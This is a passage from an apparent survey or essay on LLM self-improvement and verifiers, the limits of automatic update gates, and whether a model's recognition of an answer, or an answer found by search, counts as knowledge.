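The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* counts a loop as self-improvement if it runs without continuous human supervision, even if it uses teacher models or separate verifiers. This definition covers both training a model on its own majority votes and training it on proofs that a proof assistant has accepted. The data-processing argument applies only to the majority votes, because a proof assistant's verdict can provide information that the model could not get from its own judgments.

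The quality of the outside check still matters. Stroebl and colleagues treat a proof checker as a perfect verifier in the sense that it never accepts an invalid proof. If it rejects some valid proofs or runs out of time, the generator can usually try again. But an accepted proof establishes only the formal statement, which may not capture what someone wanted to prove. Unit tests are also outside checks, but they accept some wrong programs, and sampling more programs can't fix that.

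An outside check doesn't guarantee a better model. In Absolute Zero, a model invents programming tasks and solves them, and code execution checks the answers. The Knights and Knaves study lists a released Absolute Zero model at 74.4% on a mathematics benchmark, against 76.0% for the study's own closed loop. But the two started from different versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the methods.

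Combining verifiers can also strengthen the signal. If two verifiers each multiply the odds of a right answer by 4 and make independent mistakes, requiring both to accept multiplies the odds by 16. For a generator that is right 30% of the time, 87% of accepted answers would then be right, compared with 63% using one verifier. When Song and colleagues combined three ways of asking Qwen-2 72B for a verdict, the gap was 3.7 points, compared with 2.5 for the best single method. The small gain suggests that the methods share many mistakes, as one would expect when the same model gives all the verdicts.

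*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) presents Weaver, a system that combines the scores of several imperfect verifiers. The gap here is the difference between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answer, so shrinking it is an improvement. On college-level multiple-choice questions with an 8-billion-parameter generator, the curves fitted to the results level off at about 84% for Weaver, 72% for majority voting and 99% for coverage. Weaver would therefore close nearly half of the gap left by majority voting.

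These limits are extrapolations, and some are hard to believe. On another question set, for example, the fitted curve for majority voting eventually reaches 100%. On the same set, the curve for a simpler ensemble levels off at 72%, slightly above Weaver's 69%, so Weaver's way of combining scores may not always be the best.

### What an automatic gate can guarantee

A verifier can judge new versions of a system as well as individual answers. A developer could use one as an automatic gate that installs a proposed version only if it is better. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no such gate can always be right if the proposed versions can be any computer programs.

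Let $p$ be the program that represents the current system and $q$ the one that represents the proposed system. In the simplest version, the score $J(p)$ is 1 if $p$ halts and outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. A gate $V(p,q)$ always halts and either accepts or rejects the update. The theorem is that no gate accepts an update exactly when $J(q)>J(p)$.

To prove it, let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p)=0$. Let $q$ be a program that runs the gate on $(p,q)$, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts and 1 if it rejects. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0 and is not an improvement. If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1 and is an improvement.

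The proof assumes that the gate is fully automatic and always returns a verdict. It also assumes that candidates can run for any length of time and can run the gate's own code. The score must depend only on what a program does, and at least two scores must be possible, one better than the other. Finally, the gate must classify every possible pair correctly. Avoiding only one kind of mistake is easy, since a gate that rejects everything never accepts a bad update.

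Moser and colleagues extend the result to gates that only have to find one improvement in a list of proposals, and to gates that use randomness but err at most a third of the time. Hiding a gate's code makes it harder to construct a program that defeats it, but such a program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover a gate that consults a person, because that gate isn't a computable procedure in the required sense.

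The theorem only weakly constrains the training loops in this section. A language model with a limit on the length of its answers always finishes, so a gate can test it on a fixed set of questions. Moser and colleagues prove that with limits on running time and on the number of proposals, a gate can find an improvement in the time-limited score whenever one exists. They also say that their theorem doesn't rule out self-improvement. The closed loops above ran into trouble because their verifiers made mistakes or their rewards favored agreement over correctness, and neither problem requires a program that refers to itself.

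Another of their results more closely resembles what happened in the majority-vote experiment. Suppose a program solves ten tasks, but too slowly for the gate's time limit, so its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. Each update makes the program fast on one task and makes it fail on another. After five updates, the measured score rises to 5 and the true score falls to 5, even though the gate evaluated the measured score correctly every time. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally rerunning the evaluation with a longer time limit, which in this example would reveal the loss after the first update.

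## Whether recognition counts as knowledge

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, ask whether any English word ends in the letters "MT". Someone who can't think of one and then hears "dreamt" might well say "I knew that already". This seems true, since they could spell "dreamt" before anyone asked. But it is odd that they couldn't answer the question if they already had the information.

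Elga and Rayo based the puzzle on Lawrence Powers's 1978 paper *Knowledge by Deduction*, where the answer is "deny". Robert Stalnaker made a similar point with arithmetic in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). Finding the prime factors of 1,591 takes much longer than confirming that they are 37 and 43. Stalnaker asked whether someone who can quickly confirm the factors, but can't quickly find them, knows what they are. He suggested that information can be accessible for one purpose and inaccessible for another.

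But most people wouldn't say "I knew that already" about 37 and 43. They know how to multiply, but they have to do it to find out that the answer is right. With "dreamt", there is hardly anything to work out. Language models can recognize answers in both ways, and a correct verdict alone doesn't show which one a model used.

### Access tables

Elga and Rayo describe a mind by listing what information is available to it in different situations. They call each situation an elicitation condition and the list an access table. Their main example is Jack, who has a neighbor named Beatrice Ogden. When someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she lives in apartment 23-H. When someone asks who lives in 23-H, he groans, mutters that he knows this, and can't come up with the name.

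| Elicitation condition | Information accessible to Jack |
|---|---|
| He hears a name and has to give the apartment | The person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden |
| He hears an apartment number and has to give the name | Nothing relevant |

The table, combined with what Jack wants, predicts what he will do. He can deliver a letter addressed to Beatrice Ogden, but he can't greet her by name through her door.

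"Accessible" here means immediately available, however the agent comes by the information. In an analogy Elga and Rayo borrow from Rohit Parikh, a customer who wants a book quickly may not care whether the seller has it in stock or prints it on demand. Elga and Rayo also leave open what kind of mind an access table describes, so members of very different alien species could have access to the same information under the same condition. This makes access tables convenient for comparing people with language models.

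Suppose a model passes yes/no questions about where Oasis played their first gig but fails the open question. Its table might look like this:

| Elicitation condition | Information accessible to the model |
|---|---|
| Open question: "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" | Nothing about the venue |
| Yes/no question about a proposed venue | It was the Boardwalk club |
| Wikipedia's article on Oasis, cut off just before the answer | It was the Boardwalk club |

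The middle row covers every venue someone might propose, so it predicts that the model will accept the Boardwalk and reject all the others. If the model also accepts the Haçienda, another Manchester club, the row is wrong. In the fuller version of their theory, Elga and Rayo give each row a coherent set of probabilities, and the probabilities of different venues for one first gig can't add up to more than 1. A model that is 90% confident of both clubs therefore needs a separate row for each. The retrained models that accepted both an outdated answer and its replacement would also need separate rows wherever only one of the two could be true.

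### Evidence that the information was there before

One view is that recognizing an answer shows the information was already present. Elga and Rayo say that when people solve the word puzzle, information they already possessed becomes accessible for a new purpose.

They defend this view against the suggestion that Jack has no belief about who lives in 23-H until he hears Beatrice Ogden's name, and then quickly forms one. They ask what was already in his mind that explains his quick answer. If nothing was, then his memories aren't part of his mental state, which is hard to accept. If he had a memory that becomes a belief only when he recalls it, we still have to say which questions make him recall it, and that amounts to giving an access table.

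This is a good argument that Jack had something in his mind before the question. But the person who confirmed the factors of 1,591 did too, since they already knew the multiplication tables and how to use them. A quick answer doesn't by itself show that someone had stored that particular fact.

Research on human memory provides more direct evidence, because people sometimes show they have part of an answer before they see any candidates. In the 1960s, Joseph Hart asked people general knowledge questions. When they couldn't answer, he asked whether they felt they would recognize the answer, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. They did better on questions where they had reported this "feeling of knowing". The options can't have produced the feeling, because people reported it first. Still, someone who knows a lot about a subject might both have the feeling and be good at eliminating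 wrong options.

That explanation works less well for tip-of-the-tongue states, in which a person feels close to recalling a word. Jack's muttering suggests he is in one. Roger Brown and David McNeill brought on such states by reading people the definitions of rare words. People who couldn't produce a word could often give its first letter or number of syllables, which the definition doesn't reveal, so they must have had some information about the word itself.

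The feeling of knowing an answer is weaker evidence on its own. Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter found that people's first impression of whether they knew the answer to an arithmetic problem depended on how familiar its numbers were, even when they had never seen the problem. In a comparable test, before seeing any candidate answers, a language model would predict which answers it will recognize or give part of an answer that it can't produce whole. Success at either task would be hard to attribute to the candidates.

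Recognition isn't just an easier form of recall, either. In Tulving's experiments, some people failed to recognize words they had learned, but recalled them when shown the words they had learned them with. An access table with a row for each cue could describe what these people remembered, but a single scale from hard tests to easy ones could not. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) cites Christopher Cherniak's explanation that we have to find relevant memories quickly and can't search all of them, so we rely on shortcuts that work differently in different circumstances.

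### What the question supplies

The opposing view is that recognition is weaker than knowledge, because the question supplies part of the answer. Someone who asks Jack whether Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H has given him the name he couldn't come up with.

We can measure how much information the question contributes. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, a paper on limited access to information, uses an example from Fred Dretske, who defined information as the elimination of possibilities. Eight employees draw straws to decide who does an unpleasant job, and Herman loses. This reduces eight possibilities to one, which is three bits of information.

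Suppose a colleague remembers only that the loser was one of the four people in accounts, where Herman works. If someone asks her whether it was Herman and she says yes, she is correct, but she has only one bit of information, and the name came from the question. If we asked her about each of the eight employees, she would wrongly say yes to the other three people in accounts. Another colleague who would say yes to Herman and no to the other seven has all three bits, even if he couldn't have come up with Herman's name.

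A single correct "yes" is poor evidence of knowledge. But if someone can also reject every plausible alternative, the information that singles out the right answer must come from them, because the questions don't contain it.

A different reason to deny that recognition is knowledge comes from Robert Audi's distinction between having a belief and being disposed to form one. Anyone who can multiply is disposed to form the belief that 37 × 43 is 1,591, but it would be strange to say that they believed it before working it out. Elga and Rayo's access tables don't distinguish information an agent has stored from information it quickly works out. That is reasonable for predicting behavior, but it means an access table can't show whether a model that gives the right verdict knew the answer before it was asked.

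### Naming the condition

Perhaps "Does the model know?" has no answer until we specify what the model is being asked to do. Elga and Rayo argue for something like this with two exams. One asks Jack to complete "The person in apartment ___ is named Beatrice Ogden", and the other asks him to complete "The person in apartment 23-H is named ___". Jack passes the first and fails the second. If we say he believes Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, we wrongly predict that he will pass both, and if we say he doesn't, we wrongly predict that he will fail both.

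Their example of a witness is stronger, because the rows of her table conflict. She confidently picks men with thin, bearded faces from police line-ups, but when she works with a sketch artist, she confidently produces a fat, beardless face. Calling her confused wouldn't distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and produces sketches of bearded ones. To say how the two differ, we have to specify which faces each picks in a line-up and which she produces with a sketch artist. Either the line-up choice or the sketch could be wrong, so recognition needn't be a better guide to the truth than production.

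The main objection to this approach is that an access table can be too detailed to predict anything. If every exact wording of a prompt has its own row, the table only lists what a model did on each prompt and doesn't predict what it will do on the next one. Elga and Rayo accept that conditions can be too narrow. They recommend conditions fine enough to account for most of an agent's behavior but coarse enough to describe it systematically. They don't say exactly how narrow the conditions should be, and they leave open whether there is a fact about which table an agent has or whether tables are only more or less useful.

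They also don't conclude that the ordinary word "believes" needs a condition attached. The simplest way to keep using the word without one would be to say that a person is confident of something if at least one row of their table gives it a high probability. David Lewis tentatively proposed a similar rule for knowledge in 1996. If Lewis's rule were right, passing yes/no questions could be enough for a model to know a fact.

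Elga and Rayo reject the rule because of the word puzzle. While the stumped solver isn't thinking of "dreamt", the relevant row gives a low probability to its being an English word with that spelling, and so a high probability to its not being one. Under the rule, the solver would be confident both that "dreamt" is a word and that it isn't. Requiring every row to agree doesn't work either, because then the solver wouldn't count as confident that "dreamt" is a word, when the solver clearly is.

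Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, add that someone who can't recall "dreamt" doesn't doubt that it is a word. Intuitively, the solver has no degree of confidence about this while working on the puzzle. Similarly, a language model's low probability of generating an answer doesn't show that the model would reject it, as Gemma's response to "Volvo Buses" illustrates.

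Elga and Rayo instead suggest comparing whole patterns of behavior. They quote Eric Schwitzgebel's description of someone who believes there is beer in the fridge. That person will look there when they want a beer, offer one to a thirsty guest and be surprised to find none. On Elga and Rayo's proposal, someone has a belief if their access table predicts enough of the behavior that normally goes with it.

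By this standard, "dreamt" is a less helpful comparison for language models than it first seems. The stumped solver can use the word in an essay, spell it, and say whether it ends in "MT", and fails only at the unusual task of finding it from its last two letters. But the models that had just begun to learn Davidson and colleagues' invented facts could judge them and hardly ever produce them. Open questions are one of the most important conditions, so these models are at best a borderline case of knowledge. A model that answers direct questions about a fact and fails only the reverse ones is much more like Jack or the stumped solver, and there is a good case that it knows the fact.

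Elga and Rayo don't say how much of the normal behavior is enough, and the answer may depend on what someone wants from the model. An editor who needs the model to check proposed dates could reasonably treat good recognition as knowledge, but a reader who needs it to supply the dates could not.

### Answers that follow from what one knows

Access tables are less suitable for answers that someone has to work out. Elga and Rayo represent the information in each row by the possible worlds (ways things could be) in which it is true. Anything that follows logically from the information is also true in all of those worlds, so each row automatically includes every consequence of its information.

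This threatens to make everyone logically omniscient, meaning they know all the consequences of what they know. Elga and Rayo try to avoid this by spreading information over many rows. A logician may know every axiom and rule needed to prove a theorem without having all the relevant information in one row. As the logician thinks through the steps, more of it becomes available in the same row, and eventually the theorem does too.

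Bjerring and Tang argue that this doesn't solve the problem, because the problem arises even when a row starts with very little information. Suppose a student has in mind the sentences "It is sunny" and "It is windy", along with the rule that joining any two true sentences with "and" gives another true one. The row then includes "It is sunny and it is windy". By the same rule, it also includes that sentence joined to "It is windy", and so on to sentences too long for anyone to follow. With a few more rules, a row could contain theorems that the student could find only through very complicated reasoning.

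Elga and Rayo could deny that anyone has even these few sentences and rules in mind at once. Bjerring and Tang reply that if minds were that fragmented, nothing would guarantee that people could draw even the simplest conclusions. Elga and Rayo could also say that the student isn't attending to the longer sentences. Bjerring and Tang find this unconvincing because the student is attending to all the parts of those sentences and to the rule that combines them.

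The objection directly affects the generator–verifier gap. The statements and rules of a Knights and Knaves puzzle determine who is lying, so if a model has all of them in one row, that row also contains the solution. The table then predicts that the model can answer the open question immediately, with no gap between checking a solution and finding one. Access tables can represent a factual gap like Jack's quite well, but they have trouble with the computational gaps found in puzzles and mathematics.

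Games raise the same difficulty. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* quotes Soysal, who argues that chess players don't stop knowing the rules or the position while they play, so it is ad hoc to blame every bad move on fragmentation. In a 2026 blog post, *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes making a move that allows checkmate in two. Someone could explain how the opponent wins, and no step would be news to him. He concludes that his problem is "one of access, not ignorance".

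According to some theories, Schwarz imagined an impossible situation in which his move was safe. He thinks fragmentation improves on these theories but is still too crude. People can often combine two or three facts and act on the result, yet fail to combine seven or eight. More generally, the mind has to retrieve information in the form a task requires. It may fail because the information is too hard to convert or because, like a badly indexed database, it can't find the relevant part.

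This describes more realistically why people fail, but it doesn't settle what they know. The rules of chess determine the result of perfect play from the opening position, but nobody has worked it out. If a failure of access never counted as ignorance, everyone who knew the rules would know that result. We need some limit on how much work it can take to reach an answer that a person already counts as knowing, and Schwarz doesn't propose one.

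*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* makes the limit part of the condition. Roughly, it says that a system has access to a piece of information, in a given condition and for a given kind of behavior, if the system is disposed to behave that way when the information holds and not otherwise. One of its examples is a machine that has a fixed time to check whether one formula follows from another by transforming the first formula step by step. The machine might confirm that a second formula follows from the first and a third from the second, but run out of time when checking whether the third follows from the first. It therefore doesn't automatically have access to every consequence of its information, so the definition avoids the problem that Bjerring and Tang raise.

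An access table for a language model should therefore include the inference budget. A model that gets a verdict right after 1,000 tokens of reasoning but not in a one-word reply has access to the answer only in the first condition. The definition also implies that a system may contain information it cannot access. The paper describes a machine with a component that registers whether the first of two numbers is even, but the machine's output depends only on whether their sum is even. The machine's behavior never reveals what that component registered, and information that a probe finds in a model's hidden states could be inaccessible in the same way.

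### Telling recognition from guessing

Before asking whether a model's recognition counts as knowledge, we need to rule out guessing. If Jack accepts Beatrice Ogden's name and rejects a film star's, he may remember only that she lives in his building. The names of other people on her floor would be a better test, because he would need to connect her with the right apartment. For the word puzzle, good wrong candidates would be "attemt" and "contemt", which look like English words but are misspelled. In general, the wrong candidates should be as familiar as the right one and of the same kind, so that only the fact being tested distinguishes them.

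The model should also face several wrong candidates for each fact. Take GPT 5.4's verdicts on the basketball games from around 2013, and suppose that it judged perfectly the half whose final scores it could produce. To accept 80% of right scores and 12% of wrong ones overall, it must have accepted the right score 60% of the time and a wrong score 24% of the time for the other games, which is much better than guessing. But if we showed it the right score and five wrong ones, and its verdicts were independent, it would accept only the right one for about 15% of those games:

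$$0.60\times(1-0.24)^5\approx 0.15$$

A verifier that guessed and said "yes" equally often would do so about 3% of the time. GPT 5.4 therefore seems to have information about many scores that it can't produce, but usually not enough to single out the right one. It can narrow down the possibilities, like the colleague who remembers only that the loser worked in accounts.

A model might do well even against hard candidates because it is familiar with certain names or phrases. The definition of access in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* suggests checking whether the verdict would have been different if the fact had been different. This is rarely possible with real facts, but an experimenter could use invented ones. One copy of a model could be trained on text saying that drug A cures disease X and drug B cures disease Y, and another copy on text with the diseases swapped. The same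 names would appear equally often in both texts. If the first copy accepts "drug A cures disease X" more readily than the second does, the difference must come from how the texts paired the names. This test could use the pairs of invented drugs and diseases that Davidson and colleagues avoided, because comparing two copies doesn't require a right answer.

A model that recognizes an answer should also accept it when the question is reworded. If a model accepts the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis "played their first gig" but rejects it when asked where they "first performed live", its success depends on the wording. But models sometimes give different verdicts even when the wording stays the same, so requiring success on every version would be too strict. It would be fairer to ask each question several times in the same words and several times in different words, then compare how often the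 verdict changes. The new wordings shouldn't add clues. "Which word ends in MT?" and "Does 'dreamt' end in MT?" belong in separate rows of the table because the second question supplies the word.

It is harder to tell whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out from the candidate. One way is to test it on answers it can't have seen in training. A model that checks the factors of large, randomly chosen numbers as accurately as those of familiar numbers is probably calculating. If a model judges invented facts no better than chance until it is trained on them, its later success depends on memory.

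Preventing the model from reasoning before its verdict is less conclusive, because a model can do some calculation within a single forward pass, and written reasoning can help it remember as well as calculate, as when Gemini listed the kings of Nepal. Reading the reasoning may help if the model clearly multiplies two numbers or states its own answer before considering the candidate, but the reasoning may not show everything that led to the verdict.

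Remembering can also take a step or two. When someone asks Jack whether the person in 23-H is Beatrice Ogden, he can start from her name, recall her apartment and see that it matches. The question gives him the name, but the link between her and the apartment comes from his memory, so it is fair to say he already knew who lived there. The person who multiplies 37 by 43 also knows the answer by the end, but the multiplication gives us no reason to think they knew it before.

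## Whether an answer found only by search belongs to the model

In the early 1980s, computer hackers prized reverse phone books, which contain the same listings as ordinary ones but sort them by number. A hacker who wanted to trick someone over the phone could first look up the person's name by number. An ordinary phone book also contains the name, but Elga and Rayo point out that finding who has the number 545-3899 would mean going through every listing on hundreds of pages.

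Suppose a program guesses six-digit passwords at random on a log-in screen that accepts only the right one. It will succeed after about a million tries on average, even though it has no information about which password is correct. Blind guessing with a perfect checker eventually finds any password, so the fact that a search would reach an answer can't be enough to show that the searcher knew it.

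The two cases differ in where the information comes from. The length of the search doesn't explain the difference, since a phone book could have more than a million listings. A reader couldn't find the right name if we replaced the phone book with random names and numbers, but replacing the guesser with another blind guesser wouldn't affect the search, because the log-in screen supplies all the information. A language model that gives the right answer once in a thousand tries falls somewhere between the two.

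### How much the generator contributed

We can measure the generator's contribution in bits, as with the eight employees in the previous section. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a question has a million possible answers and only one is right. Picking one answer out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, which is about 20 for a million. If a generator gives the right answer with probability $p$, the total divides into two parts:

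$$\log_2 N=\underbrace{\log_2(Np)}_{\text{from the generator}}+\underbrace{\log_2(1/p)}_{\text{still needed}}$$

| Generator | Probability of the right answer | Bits supplied | Bits still needed | Coverage with 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guesser | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | 20 | 0.1% |
| Partly informed | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 10 | 63% |
| Often right | 1 in 2 | 19 | 1 | Almost 100% |

The partly informed generator has supplied half of the information, which cuts the average search from a million tries to a thousand.

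The number of bits depends on how many answers were possible. In the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition that researchers often use to test models, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a generator that is right once in 1,000 tries does no better than chance. For most open questions, nobody can say exactly how many answers are possible, so the number of bits is only a rough guide.

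The count also doesn't depend on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model gives the right answer once in 1,000 tries, the count is 10 bits whether the model gives one particular wrong answer half the time or spreads its mistakes evenly. But in the first case, anyone who asked the model would conclude that it believed the wrong answer.

### Who picks out the answer

The other 10 bits have to come from whatever picks the right answer out of the samples, which could be the model itself. If the generator is right once in 1,000 tries, the verifier must accept right answers at 999 times the rate it accepts wrong ones ($t/e = 999$) for half of the accepted answers to be right. A verifier that accepts 80% of right answers could then accept only 0.08% of wrong ones. The verifier in the second section had a ratio of 4, which is worth two bits, and only 0.4% of the answers it accepted from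 this generator would be right. If a model's own verdicts were good enough to pick out the answer, the case for crediting the model would be strong, because nothing outside it would have supplied the missing information.

A test outside the model can also pick the correct answer from the candidates, but only some tests have the answer stored in them. A log-in screen checks guesses against a stored password. A calculator can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051 without having the factors stored, and it can reject wrong factors of any other number equally well. It would be odd to say that the answer had belonged to the calculator all along, because the question and the rules of arithmetic determine the answer and the search works it out.

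Sometimes a person supplies the missing bits without noticing. In the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that questioners made small involuntary movements when the horse reached the right number, which cued him to stop. A user who already knows a date and keeps asking a model until it gives that date supplies the missing bits in much the same way. When coverage is measured, the answer key also supplies all the bits that the generator didn't.

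### Four accounts of when the model has the answer

On the most generous account, any answer a model could reach belongs to it, however much search that takes. The password guesser is a decisive objection to this account. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that choosing tokens at random would also eventually produce a correct answer.

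A natural fix is to credit the model only with answers it can reach within a stated amount of computation. Aaronson gives an example from mathematics where the computation required seems to affect what people count as known. In 2011, the largest known prime was $2^{43112609}-1$. A simple program is guaranteed to find the next prime after it eventually, but nobody would have called that next prime known. Aaronson suggests this is because there is a fast method for writing out the digits of $2^k-1$, while no comparably fast method is known that provably finds the next prime.

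Aaronson's criterion allows some searching. Cramér's conjecture says that the gap between neighboring primes with $n$ digits is never more than about $n^2$. A proof would guarantee that a program could find the next prime by testing relatively few numbers, and Aaronson says that the next prime would then count as known. So an answer found only by search can count as known if the search is guaranteed to be short.

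More generally, Aaronson suggests that knowing something often means having a method for answering a whole family of questions in a reasonable amount of time. He raises several objections himself. One is that the same question can belong to several families, so what a person knows depends on which family they recognize it as belonging to. It is hard to tell whether most large numbers are composite, but anyone who notices that 432,150 ends in 0 can see at once that it is. Another is that complexity theory describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger. Perfect play on an ordinary chessboard might take about $10^{60}$ steps, which formally counts as efficient because it is a fixed number. Aaronson doesn't think complexity theory has come close to a satisfying account of knowledge. It also doesn't determine whether a language model should be allowed 100 samples or 10,000, so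 we have to choose a limit and state it. With a limit of 1,000, for instance, the answers that a probe ranked first but the models in *Inside-Out* never produced would not count.

A budget also gives the wrong result when there are few possible answers. Someone who answers a yes/no question by tossing a coin will almost always reach the right answer within ten tries, without knowing anything about the question.

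This suggests requiring the generator to favor the right answer well above chance. The coin-tosser fails this test, while the model that picks the right answer from a million possibilities once in 1,000 tries passes. But the requirement is too weak on its own. Suppose a model raises the probability of a long password from $10^{-30}$ to $10^{-12}$. It has supplied about 60 bits of information, yet even a billion samples would almost certainly miss the password. A model can also favor the right answer well above chance while favoring a wrong one far more.

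The remaining account credits the whole system of generator, checker and search. This is often reasonable for a customer who only wants correct answers, but it doesn't identify what the model contributed. Aaronson's reply to an argument about waterfalls suggests a way to find out. Some philosophers have argued that, with the right labels for its states, a waterfall could count as playing chess. Aaronson answers that translating chess positions into waterfall states and back would amount to solving the chess problem. He conjectures that any chess program that consulted a waterfall could play equally well without it, using similar time and memory.

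We can test whether a language model contributed to a generate-and-check search by replacing it with a blind guesser. If the search still succeeds within the budget, the model contributed nothing essential. We should also ask whether the checker could have solved the problem alone. Complexity theorists take a similar precaution when they compare fairly easy problems. They use only reductions that they believe are too weak to solve the problems directly, because a stronger reduction could find the answer without relying on the problem it reduces to. The replacement test credits neither the model nor the checker if each could have found the answer alone, because replacing one still leaves the other able to find it.

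The accounts give these results for four cases:

| Case | Reachable at any cost | Reachable in 1,000 tries | Favored well above chance | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind guesser, six-digit password, log-in screen | Yes | Almost never | No | Guesser and screen |
| Coin toss, yes/no question, answer key | Yes | Yes | No | Coin and key |
| Model right once in 1,000 tries, a million possible answers, outside test | Yes | Usually | Yes | Model and test |
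| The same model, picking out the answer by its own verdicts | Yes | Usually | Yes | The model alone |

None of these accounts works well alone, but combining them works better. An answer belongs to the model if the model can both find it and pick it out within a stated budget, and a blind guesser in its place would fail. The case in the bottom row meets this standard. In the row above it, the model supplied about half of the information, and it is more accurate to say this than to say that the model knew the answer or that it didn't.

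### Searching inside a chain of thought

A model could factor 8,051 by trying 2, 3, 5 and so on in its chain of thought until it reaches 83. Alternatively, a program could ask the model for possible factors one at a time, check each by division and stop when one works. People are more inclined in the first case to say that the model found the answer, even though the possible factors might be identical in both.

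Aaronson raises a similar question about people, who could slowly carry out a sophisticated algorithm with pencil and paper. He asks why pencil and paper should be allowed when a computer isn't. A chain of thought is a bit like the paper, because it stores intermediate results while the model chooses what to write and how to use it. A program that performs the divisions does part of the work itself. The important difference is therefore whether the model or the program proposes answers, checks them and decides when to stop. Where the search happens matters only because it usually changes which of them does these things. If the program merely passed the model's own verdicts back to it, there would be little reason to treat that search differently from one in a chain of thought.

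Where the search happens can also affect how much computation it takes. Later steps in a chain of thought can build on earlier ones, which independent samples can't do. A six-digit combination lock takes up to a million tries if it only signals when the whole number is right. If it clicked whenever a single digit was right, 60 tries would be enough. Aaronson makes the same point about evolution, which creationists compare to a tornado assembling a 747 in a junkyard. The number of tornadoes needed would grow exponentially with the number of parts, whereas evolutionary processes can often find good solutions in far fewer steps. A model that can recognize a promising partial answer can likewise reach answers that it wouldn't find in a thousand independent attempts.

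Parikh's analogy of a bookseller who prints books on demand supports counting answers found only by search as the model's. Working something out can be faster than remembering it. Aaronson notes that people may need a moment to recall that 91 is composite, though they have probably come across the fact before, but can immediately agree that 83,190 is composite without ever having thought about it. However, the bookseller analogy assumes that the bookseller has the text to print. A shop that printed random pages until the customer recognized the right book would also deliver it eventually, but the customer would have supplied the text.

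One solution printed by Yue and colleagues involves search both within the solution and across samples. The problem is to find how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first got a negative number, wrote that this was impossible and started again. Its second attempt ended in the false equation 900 = 1,924, so it tried a third time and reached the right answer, 73. The model's own checks rejected the first two attempts, but the researchers had selected this solution from 2,048 samples drawn for the hardest problems, so those checks account for only part of the selection.

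### Whether training adds answers or surfaces them

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it better at producing solutions it could already reach. They compared models before and after training that rewarded only correct final answers or programs that passed their tests. They used problems in mathematics, programming and reasoning about pictures, and in some cases drew up to 1,024 samples per problem.

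The trained models did much better in one try, but the original models usually caught up and then overtook them as the number of samples grew. On one science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model had about 9% higher coverage with 128 samples before training than after it. The table shows what happened when the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 new ones:

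| Training steps | Training problems, one try | Training problems, 256 tries | New problems, one try | New problems, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Single-try accuracy on new problems nearly tripled, while coverage fell by about 5 points. Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model", meaning the model before this training.

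Their own results are a little less uniform than this suggests. They compared six versions of reinforcement learning, and on an easier benchmark all six trained models had higher coverage than the original model with 256 samples, by up to 1.2 points. On the 821 new problems, three of the six had higher coverage. These differences are small, and more samples might reverse them, but the loss of coverage is clearest after long training.

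Limited sampling during training may explain why coverage didn't grow. Each step used 128 problems and 8 sampled answers per problem, so over 450 steps the model made about 230 attempts at each training problem. A solution with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would have only about a 20% chance of appearing in those attempts, unless training on other problems made it more likely. Reinforcement learning can't reward a solution that never appears. The number of attempts is also close to the 256 samples used in the evaluation, so the problems on which training could reward a correct answer were mostly ones the evaluation already counted as solvable. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of answers per problem from 8 to 32, coverage improved slightly, but the original model still overtook the trained one.

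Elga and Rayo remark that arranging information in a database for easy access for one purpose often makes it less accessible for another, and this may apply to the trained model's loss of coverage. Less variety in the answers explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, its coverage improved a little but remained below the original's.

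By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's written solutions had clearly higher coverage than the original model at every number of samples. This is evidence that the measure can detect added abilities. The result also fits the bit count, because a stronger model's solution supplies far more information than a verdict of right or wrong.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the trained model's solutions were already in the original model's distribution. They measured perplexity, a score of how poorly a model predicts a text, averaged over its tokens. The trained model's solutions were about as predictable to the original model as its own most predictable ones. This is weak evidence, partly because it comes from only two problems and partly because averaging hides rare steps. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, one decisive token with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would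 raise the perplexity by less than 1% but make the solution about a thousand times less likely to be sampled.

### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Lucky guesses are a serious problem for coverage in mathematics. Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 samples for each of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. They list 23 problems that the 7-billion-parameter model could solve before training, and afterwards it could solve 19 of these and no others. Guessing whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random, with 1,024 tries per problem, would also hit the right answer to about 19 of the 30. Models don't guess like this, so their successes may not be luck, but counting right answers can't rule it out.

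Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the solutions to the hardest problems each model had solved. On school mathematics, the original model had at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 hardest problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model sometimes got right without reasoning. The original model had a sound solution to 5 of the 6 hard problems they could judge, and the trained model to 4 of 6.

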